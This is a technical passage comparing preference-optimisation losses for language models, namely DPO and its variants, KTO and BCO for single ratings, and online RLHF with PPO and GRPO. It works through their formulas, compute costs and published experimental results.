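| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Most of the 7B model's gain with NCA came from two sets of arithmetic word problems. Before this experiment, Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned only the larger model on the preferred solutions, so some of the smaller model's gain may be what SFT on those solutions would have given. DPO's damage to the larger model is harder to dismiss. For a mathematical problem, often only a correct solution is acceptable, so probability taken from it usually moves to a worse response. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may suit general instructions better,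 where the preferred response is only the better of two.

Because the loss can't distinguish these cases, a developer should record the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately during training. If those of the preferred responses fall, sampling a few responses from the model will show whether the probability has moved to rewordings or to something worse.

### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

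Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes the shape of the loss. Most preference pairs have only one label, so nothing in the data contradicts it, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

loss = ( gap − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats, and a larger gap raises the loss. The loss still depends only on the gap, so it is zero both when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change by +2 and −3 nats and when they change by −4 and −9. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

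Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and divides each log probability by the length of the response:

loss = −log σ( β · avg log p(w) − β · avg log p(l) − γ )

The averages are per token, and γ is a margin. Dividing by length makes the gap between the two responses much smaller, so SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which tuned SimPO for an 8-billion-parameter model, used β from 2 to 10 and γ from 1 to 3. The expression inside σ is positive only if the average log probabilities differ by more than γ/β, which at those settings is 0.3 to 0.5 nats per token. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyzes SimPO's sensitivity to β and γ and replaces them with a single threshold, which is computed before training from the spread of reward gaps.

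Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) joins preference training with SFT in one stage, also without a reference model:

loss = −log p(w) − λ log σ( log odds(w) − log odds(l) )

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and the odds are p/(1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the other, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The cross-entropy part is 0.69, and the preference part, before multiplying by λ, is 0.51. Training on the preference part widens the gap between the two responses' odds, while the cross-entropy part keeps the preferred response likely.

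### Why responses get longer

Raheja and Pochhi list increasingly long responses as a common failure of preference training. One cause is that a small β amplifies slight preferences in the labels. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only log 1.5, or about 0.41. But at β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that wrote the longer version half the time before training would then write it 98 per cent of the time. The same would happen in reinforcement learning with that β and an accurate reward model.

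Another cause is specific to losses that add up log probabilities over a whole response. Suppose training strengthens a stylistic habit that both responses share, adding 0.02 nats to each token's log probability. A preferred response of 300 tokens gains 6 nats and a rejected one of 200 gains 4, so the gap grows by 2 nats even though the model learned nothing that distinguishes them. SimPO averages over tokens, so both scores would rise by 0.02 and the gap would stay the same. DPO also makes the shorter response's end marker less likely, along with its other tokens. These effects would reverse if the rejected responses were the longer ones.

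SimPO removes the effect of summing log-probabilities over tokens, but not the annotators' preference for longer responses. Before training, developers can count how often the preferred response is the longer one. If it is longer in far more than half of the pairs, they can add pairs in which the shorter response won or drop some in which the longer one won. This addresses the cause more directly than changing the loss. These steps matter even more when an LLM supplies the labels, because Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

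### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on preferences, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a test with film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, each at its best temperature. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. In dialogue, DPO was the only method using similar compute whose responses beat the preferred ones in the test set.

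People also compared the summaries directly, and preferred DPO's to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The sampling error is about 3 points if each of the 272 respondents judged one pair. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47 per cent of the time when asked only which was better, and 54 per cent when also asked to consider conciseness. DPO became popular because these results showed it matching a much more complicated method, but they come from weak models and one implementation of PPO.

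### Whether the variants still differ after equal tuning

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They started every method from the same SFT model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. In their main tests, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters responded to general instructions and summarized Reddit posts, and LLM judges compared the outputs.

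After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Whether the loss compared the two responses or scored each one separately mattered most. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare them, while NCA scores them separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from biases tied to particular prompts. Anything that shifts the scores of both responses to a prompt equally cancels in a comparison, as Z did in the derivation, but a loss like NCA has to fit it. NCA's protection against falling likelihood therefore seems to come with worse performance on general instructions. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the same pattern for mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models, which is hard to reconcile with NCA's large lead in the reasoning tests by Chen and colleagues.

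The same experiments weaken the case for ORPO's single-stage training. ORPO worked better after a separate SFT stage and with a β added to its preference term. Most methods also reached at least 95 per cent of their full score with only 5 to 10 per cent of the roughly 208,000 SFT examples.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on grade-school mathematics, using five runs of each on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. None was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8 per cent, but the test could have missed sizeable improvements. After correction for the number of comparisons, it could reliably detect only a true advantage of at least 7 or 8 points, assuming a variant's results varied as much between runs as DPO's did. ORPO averaged 53.9 per cent, and DPOP, a variant of DPO that also discourages lowering the preferred response's likelihood, averaged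 53.6. Plain SFT on correct solutions scored 54.4 in a related set of runs. These three high scores are consistent with the idea that raising the preferred response's likelihood matters when that response is a correct solution, although the test can't confirm it.

SimPO was the one significant exception, at 38.2 per cent, probably more because of its settings than the method itself. Li used published defaults instead of tuning each variant, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. At those settings, the two responses' average log probabilities must differ by 5 nats per token to reach the margin, at least ten times the usual requirement.

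The order reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 85.8 per cent, DPO 83.9, IPO 81.4 and SFT 76.4. Li's main measure accepted only answers in the required format. When the scoring program accepted an answer anywhere in the response, SimPO's score fell to about 80.9 and SFT's rose to about 80.3. Nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT therefore came from putting answers in the required format. Li's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems, so neither ranking is strong evidence of what readers like.

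*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests SimPO more fairly, with tuned settings. SimPO averaged 62.4 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for DPO. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark closest to human preference, on which SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO scored 36.1.

These comparisons give little reason to replace DPO with another pairwise loss. The differences that remain after tuning are small or depend on the task, and none of the studies included human comparisons of the tuned models.

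### MMPO, a loss that reduces to SFT

The search for a simpler loss continues. Najafi and Fyshe (2026) proposed MMPO at the EACL conference in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. They start from the same reward objective as DPO but leave out the part that encourages varied output. They treat the two responses as a sample of everything the model might write, and maximise the log of their summed probability, weighted by reward. Each response gets a score s, which is its log probability under the trained model plus a number between 0 and 1 computed from the reference model. With a DPO-style term added, the loss is

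loss = −log( exp s(w) + exp s(l) ) − log σ( s(w) − s(l) )

The second term equals log( exp s(w) + exp s(l) ) − s(w). The two logarithms cancel, so the loss is −s(w). For example, if s(w) is −100 and s(l) is −103, the two terms are 99.95 and 0.05, which sum to 100.

Training changes only the log probability within s(w), so the gradient is exactly that of cross-entropy on the preferred response. The rejected response, the reference model and β have no effect on it. The program that Najafi and Fyshe print computes the same two terms. This explains why MMPO is stable across values of β, which they present as a main advantage over DPO. Removing the step that scales the reference scores should change nothing either, but they report slightly different results without it, so either those differences are noise or the experiments used different code.

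If the experiments did use the printed loss, they compare DPO with SFT on the preferred responses. Two LLM judges compared each trained model with its own starting point, correcting for length. The best win rates were:

| Model | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 63.4% |

A win rate of 16 per cent means that DPO made the smallest model much worse, which suggests poor settings. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by how often a model scored the preferred response above the other, without evaluating the responses it generated. With the 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained with LoRA, the two methods had similar win rates, and DPO preserved more general ability, with an average accuracy of 57.4 per cent against 54.8 for the other method.

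They also report that DPO always beat SimPO. But they only tried β from 0.01 to 0.5, and the SimPO formula they print doesn't divide by length, so we can't conclude much from this about SimPO at its usual settings.

SFT on preferred responses failed in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, where the summaries came from a model much like the one being trained. By contrast, most of the pairs for MMPO came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated responses from various models. A small model can learn a lot by imitating the best of these responses. Any pairwise loss should therefore have to beat a baseline of SFT on the preferred responses, especially when stronger models wrote them.

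### What a pair costs

For a model with N parameters, training on a pair of equally long responses takes 12N operations per token position, twice as many as SFT on the preferred response alone. A reference model adds 2N per token of each response.

| Training | Operations per position |
|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred response | 6N |
| SimPO, ORPO | 12N |
| DPO, IPO, NCA | 16N |

Storing the reference model's outputs reduces the total compute over three passes through the data from 48N to 40N per position, compared with 18N for SFT. It also keeps the second set of weights out of memory during training. ORPO also avoids a separate SFT stage, but this saves little compute if that stage needs only a tenth of the usual data.

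Human labels usually cost far more than the computation. One pass of DPO over 60,000 pairs of 400-token responses with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the prompts. That is about two hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed, which costs less than $10 at Li's assumed rate of $3 an hour. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at $500,000. At these prices, doubling the operations per position hardly matters, and a developer gains more from checking the labels than from choosing a loss without a reference model.

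LLM judges make labels much cheaper, at the risk of teaching the model the judge's preferences. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses no judgements of individual responses. It pairs responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and treats the larger model's response as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by about 6 points with DPO and 5 with SimPO, even though both Qwen models were much smaller than the model being trained. Such pairs can improve general ability at almost no cost, but they contain information about readers' preferences only where the larger model already satisfies them better than the smaller one.

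## Learning from single good-or-bad ratings

For a preference pair, someone has to compare two responses to the same prompt. A single rating needs a verdict on only one response, and chatbot users supply such verdicts for free when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes most feedback in practice as ratings of this kind, with no matching second response. Some ratings don't need a person. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, gets feedback by running the code that a model writes. DPO can use single ratings only where the data include both a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

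*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known loss for single ratings, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). The loss is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people judge gambles suggested its shape.

### The KTO loss

KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, r = log( p(y)/ref(y) ). Instead of comparing two responses, it compares one response's log-ratio with a reference point z, which all the examples in a batch share:

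loss if rated good = λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ]

loss if rated bad = λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable responses, are both 1 by default. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio r is 5 and the reference point z is 1. Then β(r − z) is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is 0.60, so the loss is 0.40 if the response was rated good and 0.60 if it was rated bad.

In theory, z is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. Estimating it properly would require sampling responses from the trained model, so the program instead pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the batch and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative. If training makes a kind of text more probable regardless of the prompt, z rises along with r, and the loss on good examples hardly falls. The program treats z as a constant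 when it computes gradients, so z only affects how much each example counts.

The mismatched pairs need a forward pass through both models. By the earlier operation counts, KTO takes 12N operations per response token, twice as many as SFT. Training on a preference pair split into two ratings therefore takes 24N operations per position, compared with 16N for DPO.

The weights determine how popular a response must be before training makes it more probable. If many people rate the same response and a share g of them approve, raising r lowers the average loss only when g exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, that threshold is one half, so KTO would make a response more probable even if only 60 per cent of users liked it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 4/3 times the total weight of the bad ones. If 80 per cent of ratings are good, this means setting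 λ_U between 3 and 4 times λ_D, which puts the threshold at 75 to 80 per cent, close to the average approval rate.

### Which examples KTO ignores

The function σ is S-shaped, so the KTO loss is steepest where r equals z and flattens on both sides. With equal weights, the gradient on a response's log probability is β times σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), where s is β(r − z). In DPO the corresponding factor is σ(e), where e is β times the amount by which r for the rejected response exceeds r for the preferred one.

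| Scaled error | KTO factor | DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| −5.9 (fits the label well) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 5.9 (contradicts the label) | 0.003 | 0.997 |

KTO and DPO both give little weight to examples the model already fits, but KTO also gives almost no weight to the examples it fits worst, which get almost full weight in DPO. At β = 0.1, a scaled error of 5.9 means the log-ratio is 59 nats on the wrong side, or about 0.2 nats per token in a 300-token response.

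This differs from the loss 1 − p, which gives little weight to any token that the model assigns low probability. In KTO every log-ratio starts at zero, so even very unfamiliar text starts with the maximum factor of 0.25. An example becomes badly misfitted only when training on other examples moves its log-ratio in the wrong direction for its label.

An isolated labelling mistake would lose its influence in this way. If most users approve of answers that admit uncertainty, and one user clicks thumbs-down on such an answer by accident, training on similar answers raises its probability too, until the wrong label has little effect. But the same can happen to a real exception, because the loss doesn't distinguish it from a mistake. If users dislike hedging only in answers about medication doses, and few ratings concern doses, a model trained with KTO may never learn the exception. Ethayarajh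 and colleagues suggest a lower β and more epochs when underfitting is a risk. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the factor for an error of 59 nats from 0.003 to 0.23.

KTO's resistance to random errors also has a mathematical explanation. With equal weights, the losses for a good and a bad label always add to 1, as 0.40 and 0.60 do in the example. If a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is 0.6 times the loss on correct labels plus 0.2, so the same model minimises both. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses with this symmetry for preference pairs. The argument fails if users make one kind of mistake more often than the other, for example by rating confident false answers as good.

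Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when users' preferences between two responses differ, the ideal KTO model always writes the one the majority prefers. They acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Results from 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 30 billion) on public preference pairs, which they split into good and bad examples for KTO. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the ones that SFT would have used as targets. When applied after SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size.

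Without SFT, KTO beat DPO with all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference with Pythia. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO without SFT made responses much longer, and its models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO without SFT kept the average length roughly the same.

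To test unbalanced ratings, the researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the good examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and raised λ_D to compensate. KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs, but DPO was a weak baseline, because in their earlier comparison it and the other methods had hardly improved on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another test, they trained Mistral 7B using KTO with only one response per prompt, which reduced the training data by 72 per cent. In GPT-4's comparisons, this model's responses beat the SFT targets 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for DPO trained on full pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

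Human annotators compared responses from the Mistral models trained on all the data with the SFT targets on 214 prompts, leaving out questions that needed specialist knowledge. They preferred KTO's responses to the targets 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were closer, at 65.2 and 60.0 per cent. This is better evidence about preference than most objectives in this field have, but it covers one model and one dataset, and nobody compared KTO's responses directly with DPO's.

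### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue more broadly that DPO and similar methods beat cross-entropy partly because they share biases found in human judgement. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than an equal gain, 2.25 times as much for the median person in a 1992 study of monetary gambles.

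The researchers call a loss "human-aware" if it values a response by its log-ratio relative to a reference point. This value must never fall as the log-ratio rises, and it must grow more slowly above the reference point. They prove that DPO and PPO meet this definition. They compared DPO and an offline version of PPO with two methods that don't meet it, conditional training and a pairwise method called SLiC. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Each group had only two methods, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. An advantage over SFT also has a simpler explanation, because SFT doesn't train on the bad responses.

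Changing one part of KTO at a time gives a sharper test. The researchers did this with Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral model, and UltraFeedback data:

| Loss | GSM8K (arithmetic) | BBH (reasoning) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| With DPO's log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| With a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
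| Good examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 | – |
| Good examples at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 | – |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

The large effects come from the shape of the loss. Replacing σ with log σ gives badly fitted examples their full weight again, and the scores drop to about DPO's level. The effect of the reference point is less certain. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the test had 200 questions and a sampling error of about 3.5 points.

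Adding loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, made results worse. Halving the weight of good examples, so that bad ones count twice as much, lowered the BBH score by 22 points, even though that ratio is close to the human factor of 2.25. Equal weights are the default, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, also used them. The human-aware category doesn't explain the results in the table either, because it includes both DPO and the log σ version, which did as badly as DPO.

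People in the gambling experiments knew how much money they stood to win or lose, but readers don't see what KTO treats as the gain or loss, which is how far training has changed a response's probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. A follow-up paper, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), also uses the finding that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and assumes that this distortion has the same shape for text as for money. It tests training methods built on that assumption, but good results can't confirm the assumption without measurements of how readers perceive a model's responses.

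Other researchers have reached similar losses without drawing on psychology. *FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, an idea borrowed from image recognition. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat β times the log-ratio as the output of a classifier that predicts whether a response was rated good. They train it with cross-entropy on the labels and prove that the combined loss on a good and a bad response to one prompt is always higher than the DPO loss on that pair, so reducing the combined loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

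Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses log σ, the shape that did badly in the table, but with a different reference point. It sets this point midway between the average scores of the good and bad responses. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 judged that KTO improved on SFT about half as much as DPO did. BCO beat DPO with one of the two models tested on that data, and with the other model on UltraFeedback. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits BCO's logarithm with keeping gradients informative across examples, which is the opposite of the argument for KTO's S-shape. So the evidence supports the shape of KTO's loss on some datasets, but it doesn't show that the shape works because it resembles human judgement.

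### When good and bad ratings come from different prompts

Splitting preference pairs into single ratings gives each prompt one good and one bad response, but real ratings are rarely so balanced. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code. The model can then lower its loss by making all code less probable, without learning what separates good code from bad.

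BCO corrects for this by training a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the chance that a rating is good. It then multiplies the loss on each bad example by the chance of a good rating divided by the chance of a bad one. If 80 per cent of responses to a type of prompt are rated good, a bad response to that type gets a weight of 4. If only 20 per cent are, it gets a weight of 0.25.

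Jung and colleagues simulated such ratings by taking one chatbot's responses at a time from UltraFeedback and counting only those with the top helpfulness score as good. KTO failed with a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of the three resulting datasets. On the third, the same model's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2 per cent with the plain classifier loss and 16.2 per cent with both the midpoint and the prompt weights. These models are old and small, but a stronger model doesn't remove the imbalance, because it comes from the data.

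### Independent tests since 2025

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. After Llama learned from ratings of Reddit summaries with KTO alone, its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by an LLM, was 38 points lower on news articles than on Reddit posts. With SFT followed by DPO, the gap was 32 points.

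KTO did better than DPO on a safety test. The researchers trained OLMo with each method on responses to cybercrime requests, without SFT first, and tested it on requests about violence. A moderation system passed 76.5 per cent of responses after KTO and 58.1 per cent after DPO. The researchers suggest that KTO's separate good and bad labels may explain the gap. But passing a moderation check doesn't show that people prefer the responses.

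KTO has done less well on Anthropic's dialogue data, where *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it scored below the method the paper proposes. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, address a more extreme imbalance between good and bad examples than the 90 per cent test. Their loss groups all unrated responses into a single item and limits how far its probability can drift, so that lowering the probability of many bad responses doesn't raise that of arbitrary text. They report that it worked about as well with one good example for every hundred bad ones as with equal numbers. In both papers the researchers were testing their own methods.

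A developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should first count the share of good ratings for each type of prompt. If the shares differ widely, BCO's weights are worth trying alongside KTO. As with pairwise losses, the baseline is SFT on the good responses alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues got results similar to SFT's when they trained KTO on only good examples, so this comparison shows whether the bad ratings help.

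## When training on fresh responses is worth the cost

DPO and KTO usually train on a fixed set of responses that people or programs judged before training began. As the model changes, it starts to write responses unlike those in the set, and the training data includes no judgements of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this problem by sampling responses from the current model throughout training. People can't judge them fast enough, so a reward model scores them. Sampling new responses takes far more compute than using a fixed set, and the model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

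### One step of RLHF

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The program subtracts β log( p(y)/ref(y) ) from the score, which penalises drift from the reference model.
4. It subtracts a baseline from the result. The difference is called the advantage.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

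Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic's prediction at each token as its baseline, so each token has its own advantage. PPO often makes several updates from one batch. To keep them small, it ignores any further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, since the model generated the batch.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic because the model writes several responses to the same prompt and their average reward serves as the baseline. If four responses get rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a good opening becomes less probable if a bad ending brings the response's reward below the average.

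### What the rollouts cost

The table shows the operations per token position for eight responses to one prompt, assuming the reward model is the same size as the trained model. It includes SFT and offline DPO, which use existing responses, for comparison.

| Training | Generation | Scoring | Reference model | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one response | – | – | – | 6N | 6N |
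| Offline DPO on one pair | – | – | 4N | 12N | 16N |
| SFT on the best of eight | 16N | 16N | – | 6N | 38N |
| Online DPO on the best and worst of eight | 16N | 16N | 4N | 12N | 48N |
| GRPO on all eight | 16N | 16N | 16N | 48N | 96N |
| PPO on all eight | 16N | 16N | 16N | 96N | 144N |

Generation is only a small part of these totals, but it can take most of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the hardware must read all of it to produce each token. At 3 terabytes per second, that takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds. When many responses are generated together, each read produces one token for every response in the batch. But each response needs memory for its own attention data, and the hardware is underused again when only the longest responses are unfinished.

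Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. They used 2020 hardware and software, so a run of the same size should be much faster now.

### Cheaper ways to use fresh responses

The simplest option is to sample n responses, keep the one with the highest reward and fine-tune on it with cross-entropy. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this expert iteration. It needs no critic, reference model or new loss, but it discards the rejected responses.

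Online DPO, which Tan and colleagues used in self-improving pretraining, learns from the worst response as well as the best. After each update, the program samples new responses for the next step.

Developers can also refresh the pairs only at intervals. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, a 2025 paper on variants of DPO, used three rounds of training. Each round mixed new pairs, labelled by a preference model, with half of an existing dataset. Refreshing at intervals takes as many operations per new pair as online DPO but less time, because the hardware can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel while training continues.

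### How much is lost by staying offline

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these schedules on the same prompts. They trained separate models for chat and mathematics, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. In mathematics, a program checked the final answers. Even the offline pairs came from the starting model's responses, so the schedules differed only in how often new responses replaced them.

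| Training | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Periodic DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9 |
| Periodic DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Periodic DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks with LLM judges, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Offline DPO achieved 46 per cent of online DPO's gain over the starting model on both benchmarks, and 56 per cent in mathematics. Refreshing every five steps recovered more than 90 per cent of the gain on both chat benchmarks. In mathematics, even refreshing every 100 steps was enough, but chat training was unstable at that interval.

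The chat experiment may make offline training look worse than it is. One pass over the 1,000 prompts took about 32 steps and training lasted 1,500, so offline training repeated the same prompts and responses about 47 times. More prompts might have narrowed the gap. Repetition is a weaker explanation for the gap in mathematics, where the researchers had more than 250,000 problems.

Online training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both chat and maths prompts, it scored 57.3 per cent on Math500 and did slightly better on the chat benchmarks than the model trained only on chat.

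A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found a clear advantage for online training. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the offline data could explain it alone. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) adds that larger models and different loss functions did not close the gap.

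The gap doesn't appear in every comparison. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores for small models over eight kinds of task. Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO, 6.36 after GRPO and 6.23 after PPO. Only ORPO moved far from the starting score, falling to 2.12, so these runs may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

Offline training can make a model lose a required output format. This happened on a narrow task in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), where the model had to write sound settings in a strict format. With a low β, DPO lost the format because its loss doesn't control the probability of responses outside the training pairs. GRPO kept the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because any malformed rollout immediately got a reward of −1. A reward model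 trained on human preferences can protect against a fault in the same way only if it gives a low reward to responses with that fault.

Developers can also combine offline and online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares several ways of doing this.

### Win rate as the quantity to judge by

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data alone can justify. They set two conditions for such a measure. If a model has only one possible response to a prompt, its score must rise with the chance that people prefer that response to an opponent model's. The score must also weight prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses by how often each occurs. They prove that only win rate and variants of it that rescale the preference probabilities meet both conditions.

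A model's accuracy at ranking fixed pairs of responses fails the second condition, because the model might almost never write those responses. This is consistent with the DeepMind finding that models can rank responses well and still write poor ones.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, RLHF optimises a form of win rate, apart from its KL penalty. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but a lower DPO loss on the way there doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed, where the loss can fall while probability moves to worse responses. Sampling fresh pairs helps, but Zhang and Ranganath show that win rate can fall even while the fully online DPO loss is falling. A developer using any version of DPO should therefore choose checkpoints by win rate.

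SFT on preferred responses doesn't have the right optimum either. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, the ideal result of this training beats that model with probability

0.5 + 2 × the variance of v(y)

where v(y) is the chance that response y beats another response from the starting model, and the variance is taken over the model's responses and averaged over prompts. In the forum where 30 per cent of answers are careful, a careful answer wins 78 per cent of such comparisons and a curt one 38 per cent. The variance is 0.0336, so SFT on preferred answers reaches a win rate of only 57 per cent, with careful answers 47 per cent of the time.

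Another of their theorems implies that a stricter filter does better. If a perfect scorer picks the best of eight answers, the chosen answer is careful 94 per cent of the time. A model that learns to match those choices has a win rate of 76 per cent, close to the maximum of 78. The starting model must produce some good answers for this to work, so varied samples help more than many near-copies.

The argument for win rate is sound given its conditions, but the second condition excludes variety. Suppose two models each tell only one joke, the jokes are different, and readers like both equally. A model that alternates between the two jokes has the same win rate as either model, although a regular user would probably prefer it. Win rate also depends on the prompts and the opponent. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the same language model is best against every opponent, but otherwise the best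 one may change with the opponent.

### When the right objective is hard to optimise

Zhang and Ranganath tested their theory on Pythia 2.8B with two public preference datasets. They used a trained judge model both to relabel the data and to measure win rates, so its preferences served as the true ones. SFT performed about as well as the theory predicted. RLHF did much worse than predicted, and so did DPO when the KL penalty was weak.

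Errors in the reward model could not explain this, because RLHF did worse when it used the judge's own preferences instead. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the best win rate over the starting model was 70 per cent with a learned reward model and 55 per cent with the judge. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the judge scored each response against one randomly sampled opponent, which added noise. The reward was also the log odds of winning, which can become extreme when the judge is confident. Using the judge's probability of a win as the reward, which stays between 0 and 1, raised the best win rate to 68 per cent.

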